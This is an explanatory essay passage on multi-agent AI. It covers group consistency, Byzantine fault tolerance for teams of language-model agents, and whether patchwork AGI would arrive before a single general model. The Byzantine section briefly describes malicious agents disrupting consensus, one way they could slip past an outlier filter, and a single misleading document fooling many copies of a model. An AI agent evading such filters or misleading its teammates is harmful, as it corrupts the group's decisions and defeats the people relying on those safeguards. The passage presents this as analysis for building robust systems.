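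This market is the strongest evidence that consistent beliefs can come from simple parts, since its traders can be foolish or contradict each other. It is compatible with List and Pettit's theorem because richer traders have more influence and a trader's bet on one statement can depend on the price of another. The market also becomes fully consistent only in the limit.

The construction isn't practical. The system has to run an ever-growing list of programs and search for prices that defeat all their bets at once, which quickly takes an impossible amount of computation. No program can calculate in general how long the prices will take to settle, because that would let us tell provable statements from refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no method can do this. The market also produces only beliefs, so somebody has to choose the goals.

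### Keeping a team of agents consistent

Teams rarely settle all their linked questions at the same time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers the rest of its budget in September, it has to take both decisions into account or revise one of them. A team of agents building a program faces the same problem, and some of its members may not know about the earlier decisions.

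Shared memory, a record that every agent can read, lets agents find out what the others have decided. But two agents may read the same entry and then change it in incompatible ways. Teams can prevent this by letting only one agent change each decision. They can also write a common specification before the work starts, which might require every part of an online shop to use euros. Giving one agent authority over a decision is one of List and Pettit's solutions on a small scale. A specification gives some decisions priority over others. The drawbacks are similar too. The agent in charge may be wrong or slow, and whoever writes the specification has to make decisions before anyone has learned from the work.

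Cursor's second system for coordinating coding agents used rules like these and had far fewer conflicts than the first, but Cursor changed so much else that we can't tell how much the rules helped. Without such rules, agents often lose track of what others have decided. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues catalogued how teams of language models fail. Some agents lost part of the conversation, and others ignored what their teammates had told them.

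Some teams of AI agents often fail to agree even when they have no stake in the outcome. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on any one of these numbers. In each round, every agent announced a number with its reasons, then voted on whether to stop. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, although no agent was trying to disrupt the game. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

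Most failures happened because the agents ran out of time, not because they settled on a wrong number. The larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 75.4% of the time when its instructions didn't mention malicious agents, but only 59.1% when they warned that some might be present. Both models are small and old, so stronger ones would probably do better. A simple rule, such as always choosing the lowest number, would have solved the task in one round. For decisions like this, developers can use ordinary software instead of leaving agents to work out a procedure in conversation.

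### How many bad contributors can a group tolerate?

Large open groups will probably include some members that are broken or malicious. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may do anything at all, including telling different members different things. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that $N$ members can be sure of reaching agreement despite $B$ Byzantine ones only if:

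$$N \geq 3B + 1$$

More than two thirds of the members must be honest, so a group of ten can tolerate three dishonest members and a group of 100 can tolerate 33.

The simplest case shows why an honest majority isn't enough. Suppose Ann and Ben are honest, and Carl tells Ann "yes" and Ben "no". Ben then tells Ann that Carl said "no", but Ann can't tell whether Carl gave them different answers or Ben is lying. If an honest fourth member, Dana, joins and Carl tells her "yes", the three honest members can share what they heard. Each then has two reports of "yes" and one of "no", so all three can go with the majority.

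The limit is less strict if members can't give different people conflicting information. If members sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, or post them where everyone can read them, an honest majority is enough for many kinds of agreement.

Members who have to agree on a number can also protect themselves by ignoring extreme values. If four honest members estimate 98, 100, 102 and 104 and a bad one says 1,000,000, the plain average is about 200,000. Dropping the highest and lowest values leaves an average of 102. In general, if there are at most $B$ bad members, dropping the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest values leaves only values within the range of the honest estimates.

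*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether 15 honest copies of a very small Llama model could agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. A theorem guarantees that some procedure lets such a group agree despite up to seven bad agents, but the models didn't find one for themselves. With two bad agents, the honest ones agreed in only one of ten runs. When software removed the extreme values before the agents saw them, they agreed in all ten. Removing extreme values also helped in a test with no bad agents, raising agreement from 60% to 100%.

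These results are encouraging, but each figure comes from only ten runs, and the bad agents were easy to catch. They had instructions to push towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer agent could evade the filter by choosing numbers within the honest range. Removing extreme values can also remove the best information. The pharmacist who knew that the lung drug was toxic gave the lowest estimate, so this method would have discarded it first.

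Agents can score most work even though they can't average it as they would numbers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which some agents propose answers and others evaluate them. The system combines the evaluations using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This limits the influence of bad evaluators as long as most are honest.

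All these guarantees depend on the number of faulty members, which is a problem when the members are copies of one model. A misleading document that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others, so a group of 100 could go from no faulty members to 90 at once.

### Can a group be an agent?

List and Pettit's early work showed that a group needs consistent judgments to pursue its purposes. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they argued that a group organised well enough to make consistent judgments can itself be an agent. They define an agent as a system that has beliefs and goals and acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. A company can meet this definition if it gathers evidence, makes plans and changes them when the evidence changes.

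They also argued that we can't always work out a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs on the same question. If the company's owners vote on the three points and deduce the conclusion from the results, the company's official view is that the guard is worth the money, although every owner disagrees. Someone who asked each owner about the guard would wrongly predict that the company won't buy it.

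Critics reply that individuals still do everything. The owners chose the rule, cast the votes and accepted the result, so a full account of their thoughts and actions explains the purchase. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig interprets statements about what a group does as statements about what its members do. On this view, calling the company an agent is a useful shorthand. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised. But a person's attitudes may depend just as completely on their neurons, and we still call people agents. The comparison is imperfect because group members, unlike neurons, have opinions of their own and can choose to leave.

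The two sides agree on more than it seems, since both need to know a group's rules as well as its members' opinions to predict what it will do. Testing AI agents separately may therefore not reveal what they will do as a team. If the agents vote only on the reasons for a plan, the team can adopt the plan even though every agent would reject it.

The rules can also determine whether a group is to blame. Elkin and Pettigrew consider a company board that is liable for an injury if it thought the injury was likely enough. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the board consists of the two contributors who disagreed about X and Y, and Y is the injury. If they average their probabilities before learning about X, the board thinks the injury is 82% likely and is liable. If they average afterwards, it thinks the injury is 50% likely and isn't liable.

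## Would a collective reach general intelligence before a single model does?

List and Pettit wrote about group agents such as companies and committees, whose members are people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI and argues that the first general intelligence may be a network of agents, called patchwork AGI, instead of a single model. None of the agents would be generally intelligent, but together they would cover the range of tasks that people can do.

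Patchwork AGI requires a period in which some network is generally intelligent but no model in it is, so a network that handed every task to one generally intelligent model wouldn't count.

### The case for a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues start from the unevenness of AI skills. A model may answer PhD-level science questions and then get something easy wrong. Developers add to the unevenness when they build agents. The tools and procedures that suit an agent to legal work, for example, may make it less useful for anything else. Agents therefore have different strengths, and a network could use each one for what it does best.

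Their example is a financial report that a group of agents can produce but no single member can produce alone. One agent searches for market news and company filings, a second extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a third writes and runs code to analyse the trends. An orchestrator assigns these jobs and writes the summary.

Such networks could grow for economic reasons, without anyone planning a general intelligence. A company with thousands of invoices to sort doesn't need the most capable model if a cheap specialist will do. Even if the top models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. Knowledge is also dispersed, as it is among traders in a market. On this view, general intelligence would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, not a single entity.

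For a collective to reach general intelligence, its agents need a common way to find and use one another. Developers have created shared protocols for this, such as Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as progress in the agents' skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, few of them will be connected. Firms took a long time to reorganise around electricity and computers, and they could be slow to reorganise around agents too.

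The network might become general gradually, as agents gain skills, or suddenly, if the agents already have all the necessary skills and somebody introduces an orchestrator that can combine them. Cursor's SQLite experiment gives some support to the possibility of a sudden change, because a new coordination system did much better than the old one in the first four hours with the same models. But that was one programming task, and a jump to general intelligence would need a similar gain in nearly every area where the agents still fell short.

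A patchwork could also give people the tasks that its agents can't do, such as work in the physical world. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this arguably makes the idea trivial, but answer that the network would still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work while people did only narrow jobs. That is a sensible way to decide who is in charge, but a poor measure of what the agents can do. For example, agents that lack long-term memory could meet this standard by sending people every task that requires it.

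### Services and societies

Comprehensive AI services, which Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is a forerunner of the patchwork. AI research and development is a collection of tasks, such as gathering data, training a model and testing it, and Drexler expected AI services to take over more and more of them. In a talk the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he summed this up as "Automated service development is general intelligence". For example, if a farmer wanted to identify a disease of cassava plants and no existing service could do it, development services would collect photographs, train a classifier, test it and add it to the existing services.

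This answers the objection that simpler networks can only route tasks to abilities some member already has. A network that can build new members doesn't have that limit. Drexler also thought services would probably come first, so the world would already have general capabilities at a superintelligent level by the time anyone built a powerful agent that could modify itself.

AI development has only partly followed this picture. Developers do use AI to build AI, but general ability appeared in single language models rather than being assembled from many narrow services. One model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers often make a specialist by adapting or instructing a general model.

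Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue more broadly that intelligence has always grown socially. They say that primates became more intelligent as their groups became larger, that language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and that writing, law and bureaucracy extended this. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the economy, but the system worked. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, and call the idea of a single, godlike mind "almost certainly wrong".

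The history of human collectives shows that organisation greatly increases what people can achieve, but each of those people was already generally intelligent. Termites have combined the work of many members for far longer than people have, and a termite colony still can't do the range of tasks that one person can. The record is therefore at least as consistent with collectives going beyond the general intelligence their members already have as with collectives reaching it from members that lack it.

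Evans and colleagues also find societies inside single models. When the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through a hard problem, their text often reads like several people questioning and correcting each other. Nobody trained the models to do this, and encouraging it made their answers more accurate. This is evidence about how to reason well, but it doesn't favour networks, because a model that can supply all sides of a debate may not need a network. A theory that counts both a network and a single model as social also can't predict which will reach general intelligence first.

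Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, base their case on diversity, which they think would protect neglected ideas in teams of AI agents as it has in science. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, partly because an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation and eventually showed it was right. In a more uniform community, the idea might have disappeared. Singer and Garzino Demo say that current multi-agent systems aren't yet as diverse as they want.

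The ulcer case is a good reason to want varied researchers, but it concerns scientific breakthroughs, which most generally intelligent people never make. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on Hong and Page's theorem, which Thompson showed doesn't support such a broad conclusion.

*Holos* (2026) suggests that AGI may emerge from a large ecosystem of agents. Moltbook is a reason for caution, because it has millions of registered agents but combines very little of what they produce.

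### A mathematical argument for agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, claim to derive the superiority of agentic systems from mathematics. They make three main assumptions:

- The world's tasks fall into $K$ separate families, each with its own rules.
- Each family is much simpler than all the tasks together. Its dimension, which is roughly the number of things that can vary independently, is at most $d$, while the dimension of the whole is a much larger number, $D$.
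- A router nearly always sends a task to the right specialist.

They then compare how quickly errors shrink as the number of training examples, $N$, grows. Leaving out constants, the errors are:

$$\text{single model: } N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad \text{specialists: } K\,N^{-1/d}$$

If $D$ is 20 and $d$ is 4, the specialists need 16 times ($2^4$) as many examples to halve their error, while the single model needs about a million times ($2^{20}$) as many.

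The formula gives the specialists a large advantage because it assumes that only they can use the structure of the world, not because there are several of them. Suppose the tasks are to predict the temperature at points along a country's roads, and each specialist learns one road. The formula treats the single model as if it had to learn the temperature of every field and forest too, although no example or question ever comes from there. But a single program that copies the answer from the nearest known point wouldn't need examples from the fields either. If the roads stay well apart, its error shrinks at the same rate as the specialists' error.

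Liao and colleagues also argue that a single model has to compromise between tasks, as in the example of two hospitals whose best weights were 0 and 10. This can happen, but a model with billions of weights can use different ones for different tasks. In Yadav's experiments with merging, one model trained on eight tasks performed nearly as well as the eight specialists. When Liao and colleagues compare error rates, they assume a model large enough to fit all its training examples, which would have little need to compromise on those examples.

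The analysis of routing is more useful. When the router is a neural network, quadrupling the number of specialists roughly doubles the rate of routing errors, unless the router also gets more training data. Sending a task to the wrong specialist also does more harm when the specialists are narrower. Adding agents therefore stops helping at some point, even in a theory designed to favour them.

They acknowledge that a single mixture-of-experts model fits the simplest version of their argument. They reply that agents can go further because agents reason over many steps, use tools and pass results along a chain. But a single agent can also use tools and work in steps. The mathematics may be a reason to divide a system into parts, but it doesn't show that the parts must be separate agents.

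It also has little bearing on general intelligence. The specialists do well on $K$ known families of tasks. A generally intelligent system also has to cope with tasks that fit none of them, and the router has no right specialist to choose for those.

### Specialists or generalists?

*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of members a collective needs by simulating teams of two to 16 agents on 30 tasks. The agents were simple search programs, not language models. Each team controlled 32 numbers and tried to find the values that gave the highest score. A generalist could interpret what many of its teammates were doing, while a specialist could do this for few or none.

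On average, the mix made little difference, but it mattered much more for particular kinds of task. Connections between agents that could interpret each other helped most when the agents had to coordinate actions that depended on one another. When agents with conflicting aims had to negotiate, teams of mostly specialists, with a few generalists as mediators, tended to do better.

The best mix also depended on how far each agent could search in one step. For teams of eight, the average scores and the steps they took were:

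| Share of the range an agent could search | Only specialists | Only generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% either way | 0.956 in 11 steps | 0.896 in 14 steps |
| 1% either way | 0.937 in 76 steps | 0.873 in 59 steps |
| 0.1% either way | 0.628 in 97 steps | 0.674 in 91 steps |

Agents with a very narrow view did better when they could interpret their teammates, because this helped them tell which direction led upwards. For agents that could search widely, the extra information complicated each decision and lowered the score.

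No mix was best for every kind of task, so a collective that had to handle the full range of human tasks might need to reorganise itself for each kind. This fits Tomašev and colleagues' emphasis on the orchestrator. But the experiment defined a specialist as an agent that understands few of its teammates, not one that knows more about law or chemistry. It therefore didn't test whether agents with different skills can add up to a general intelligence.

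### The case for a single model

Single models have been improving in areas where they were weak. On Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part test, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, which came out less than two and a half years earlier. Neither model had a network of specialists to make up for its weaknesses.

Some of the weaknesses that Tomašev and colleagues mentioned in December 2025 are already out of date. They wrote that most models couldn't handle software tasks longer than about three hours. That figure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and 16 hours is the most its tasks can reliably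 measure. The financial report is also a weaker example than it was, because one agent can now have the tools to search, read filings and run code.

Completing longer tasks isn't the same as having broader abilities, however, and METR's figures come mostly from software tasks. Genewein and colleagues report relatively broad agreement that current methods alone won't produce human-level AGI. They list the ability to keep learning after training and a practically unlimited working context among the missing pieces. A patchwork of the same models would also lack these abilities, unless the way it combined its members provided them.

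The economic argument also has a gap. It gives companies a good reason to use many cheap specialists, but a specialist that sorts invoices for less money than a top model doesn't widen the range of tasks AI can do. For a network to become general before any single model does, its specialists have to do things the best model can't do at any price. An economy could consist almost entirely of cheap specialists and still have a single model as its most general member.

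Access to dispersed knowledge can also make a network more useful without making it more generally intelligent. A hospital's agent may be able to read records that no outside model will ever see, so a network that includes this agent can answer questions that other systems can't. But an educated adult who can't read those records is no less generally intelligent.

A team's generality may come from the model its agents share. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's AI collectives as often superficial. Developers typically give the same general model different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. If a lawyer agent, a programmer agent and a translator agent are all copies of one model, that model could already do all three jobs. Noam Brown similarly gave most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof to OpenAI's model.

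Tomašev and colleagues count copies as an advantage because agents based on the same model are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies also have the same weaknesses, and the patchwork needs agents that differ enough to fill each other's gaps. A network might find a workable compromise between similarity and variety, but it can't have the full benefit of both.

### When do copies count as a collective?

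Copies of one model acquire different information as they work. One may have read a company's contracts while another has tested its software for six hours, so each can give the other new information. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, work on different parts of a problem and then combine the results. If a collective is a group whose members each contribute something, these copies are a collective, even though they have the same weights.

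Even if they count as a collective, the generality may come from the underlying model rather than the group. The fairest comparison is with one agent that has the same model, files and tools, and as much total computation as the team. If that agent can do the same range of tasks, only more slowly, the range comes from the model. If it can't, the team has added something, as Park and colleagues' teams of five seem to have done on the game LP85, though one game is very far from the full human range.

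Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances and hold it to the same standard whether it has one instance or many, so they don't have to draw a line between an individual and a collective. They leave open how much a group of identical language models can gain from working together, noting that much of the benefit in human organisations comes from members who have specialised.

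They also expect collectives to matter after AGI. Their paper describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: making AGI systems larger, finding new methods, combining many AGIs into collectives, and having AI improve itself. The members of these collectives are already generally intelligent, as people are when they form companies. Matija Franklin co-wrote both this paper and the one on patchwork AGI, and the two describe the division of labour between agents in almost the same words. The papers are compatible, since agents could combine before AGI and again after it. But if single models become general first, general intelligence won't have begun with collectives, though they will matter for what comes next.

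### Which observations would decide it?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, across enough areas to count as general. This is the right test, though it would also require testing each agent separately. They also suggest watching for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. That would be easier to measure but much less informative, because agents can exchange many messages without achieving anything.

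Researchers could also change one part of a network at a time.

| Change | Expected result if the network is a patchwork | Expected result if one model supplies the generality |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every specialist with a copy of the best model | The network loses abilities | Costs rise, but abilities hardly change |
| Give a single copy of the best model the same tools and total computation | It can't do many of the tasks | It does nearly all of them, perhaps more slowly |
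| Keep the agents and improve the orchestrator | New abilities appear in many areas | Work mostly becomes faster or cheaper |
| Release a better general model | Teams keep their advantage in many areas | The advantage shrinks on ordinary tasks |

The experiments on teams offer some evidence about the last row. Gains from teamwork tend to shrink as the underlying model improves, but Wang and colleagues found that teams of a stronger model still gained a lot on hard tasks. If this pattern continues, a single model could master the tasks that people do routinely while teams remain ahead on the most difficult problems. That would fit the order in which Genewein and colleagues place them. But what is hard for a model may be easy for a person, such as remembering what happened at work last week. If single models keep failing at a few such tasks and a network works around those failures, the patchwork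 could still reach general intelligence first.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a more specific prediction, based on a test of causal reasoning called CausalT5k. Leading models score at least 96% on the test's safety measure for questions about what tends to occur together, but only 20–75% for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The paper predicts that larger models and more training in reasoning won't narrow this gap to within 10 points, but that adding a coordination layer to an unchanged model should close most of it. A single model that closed the gap by itself would refute the prediction. Confirming the prediction wouldn't show that AGI needs a collective, however, because a developer could build the layer's functions, such as checking and persistent memory, around one model.
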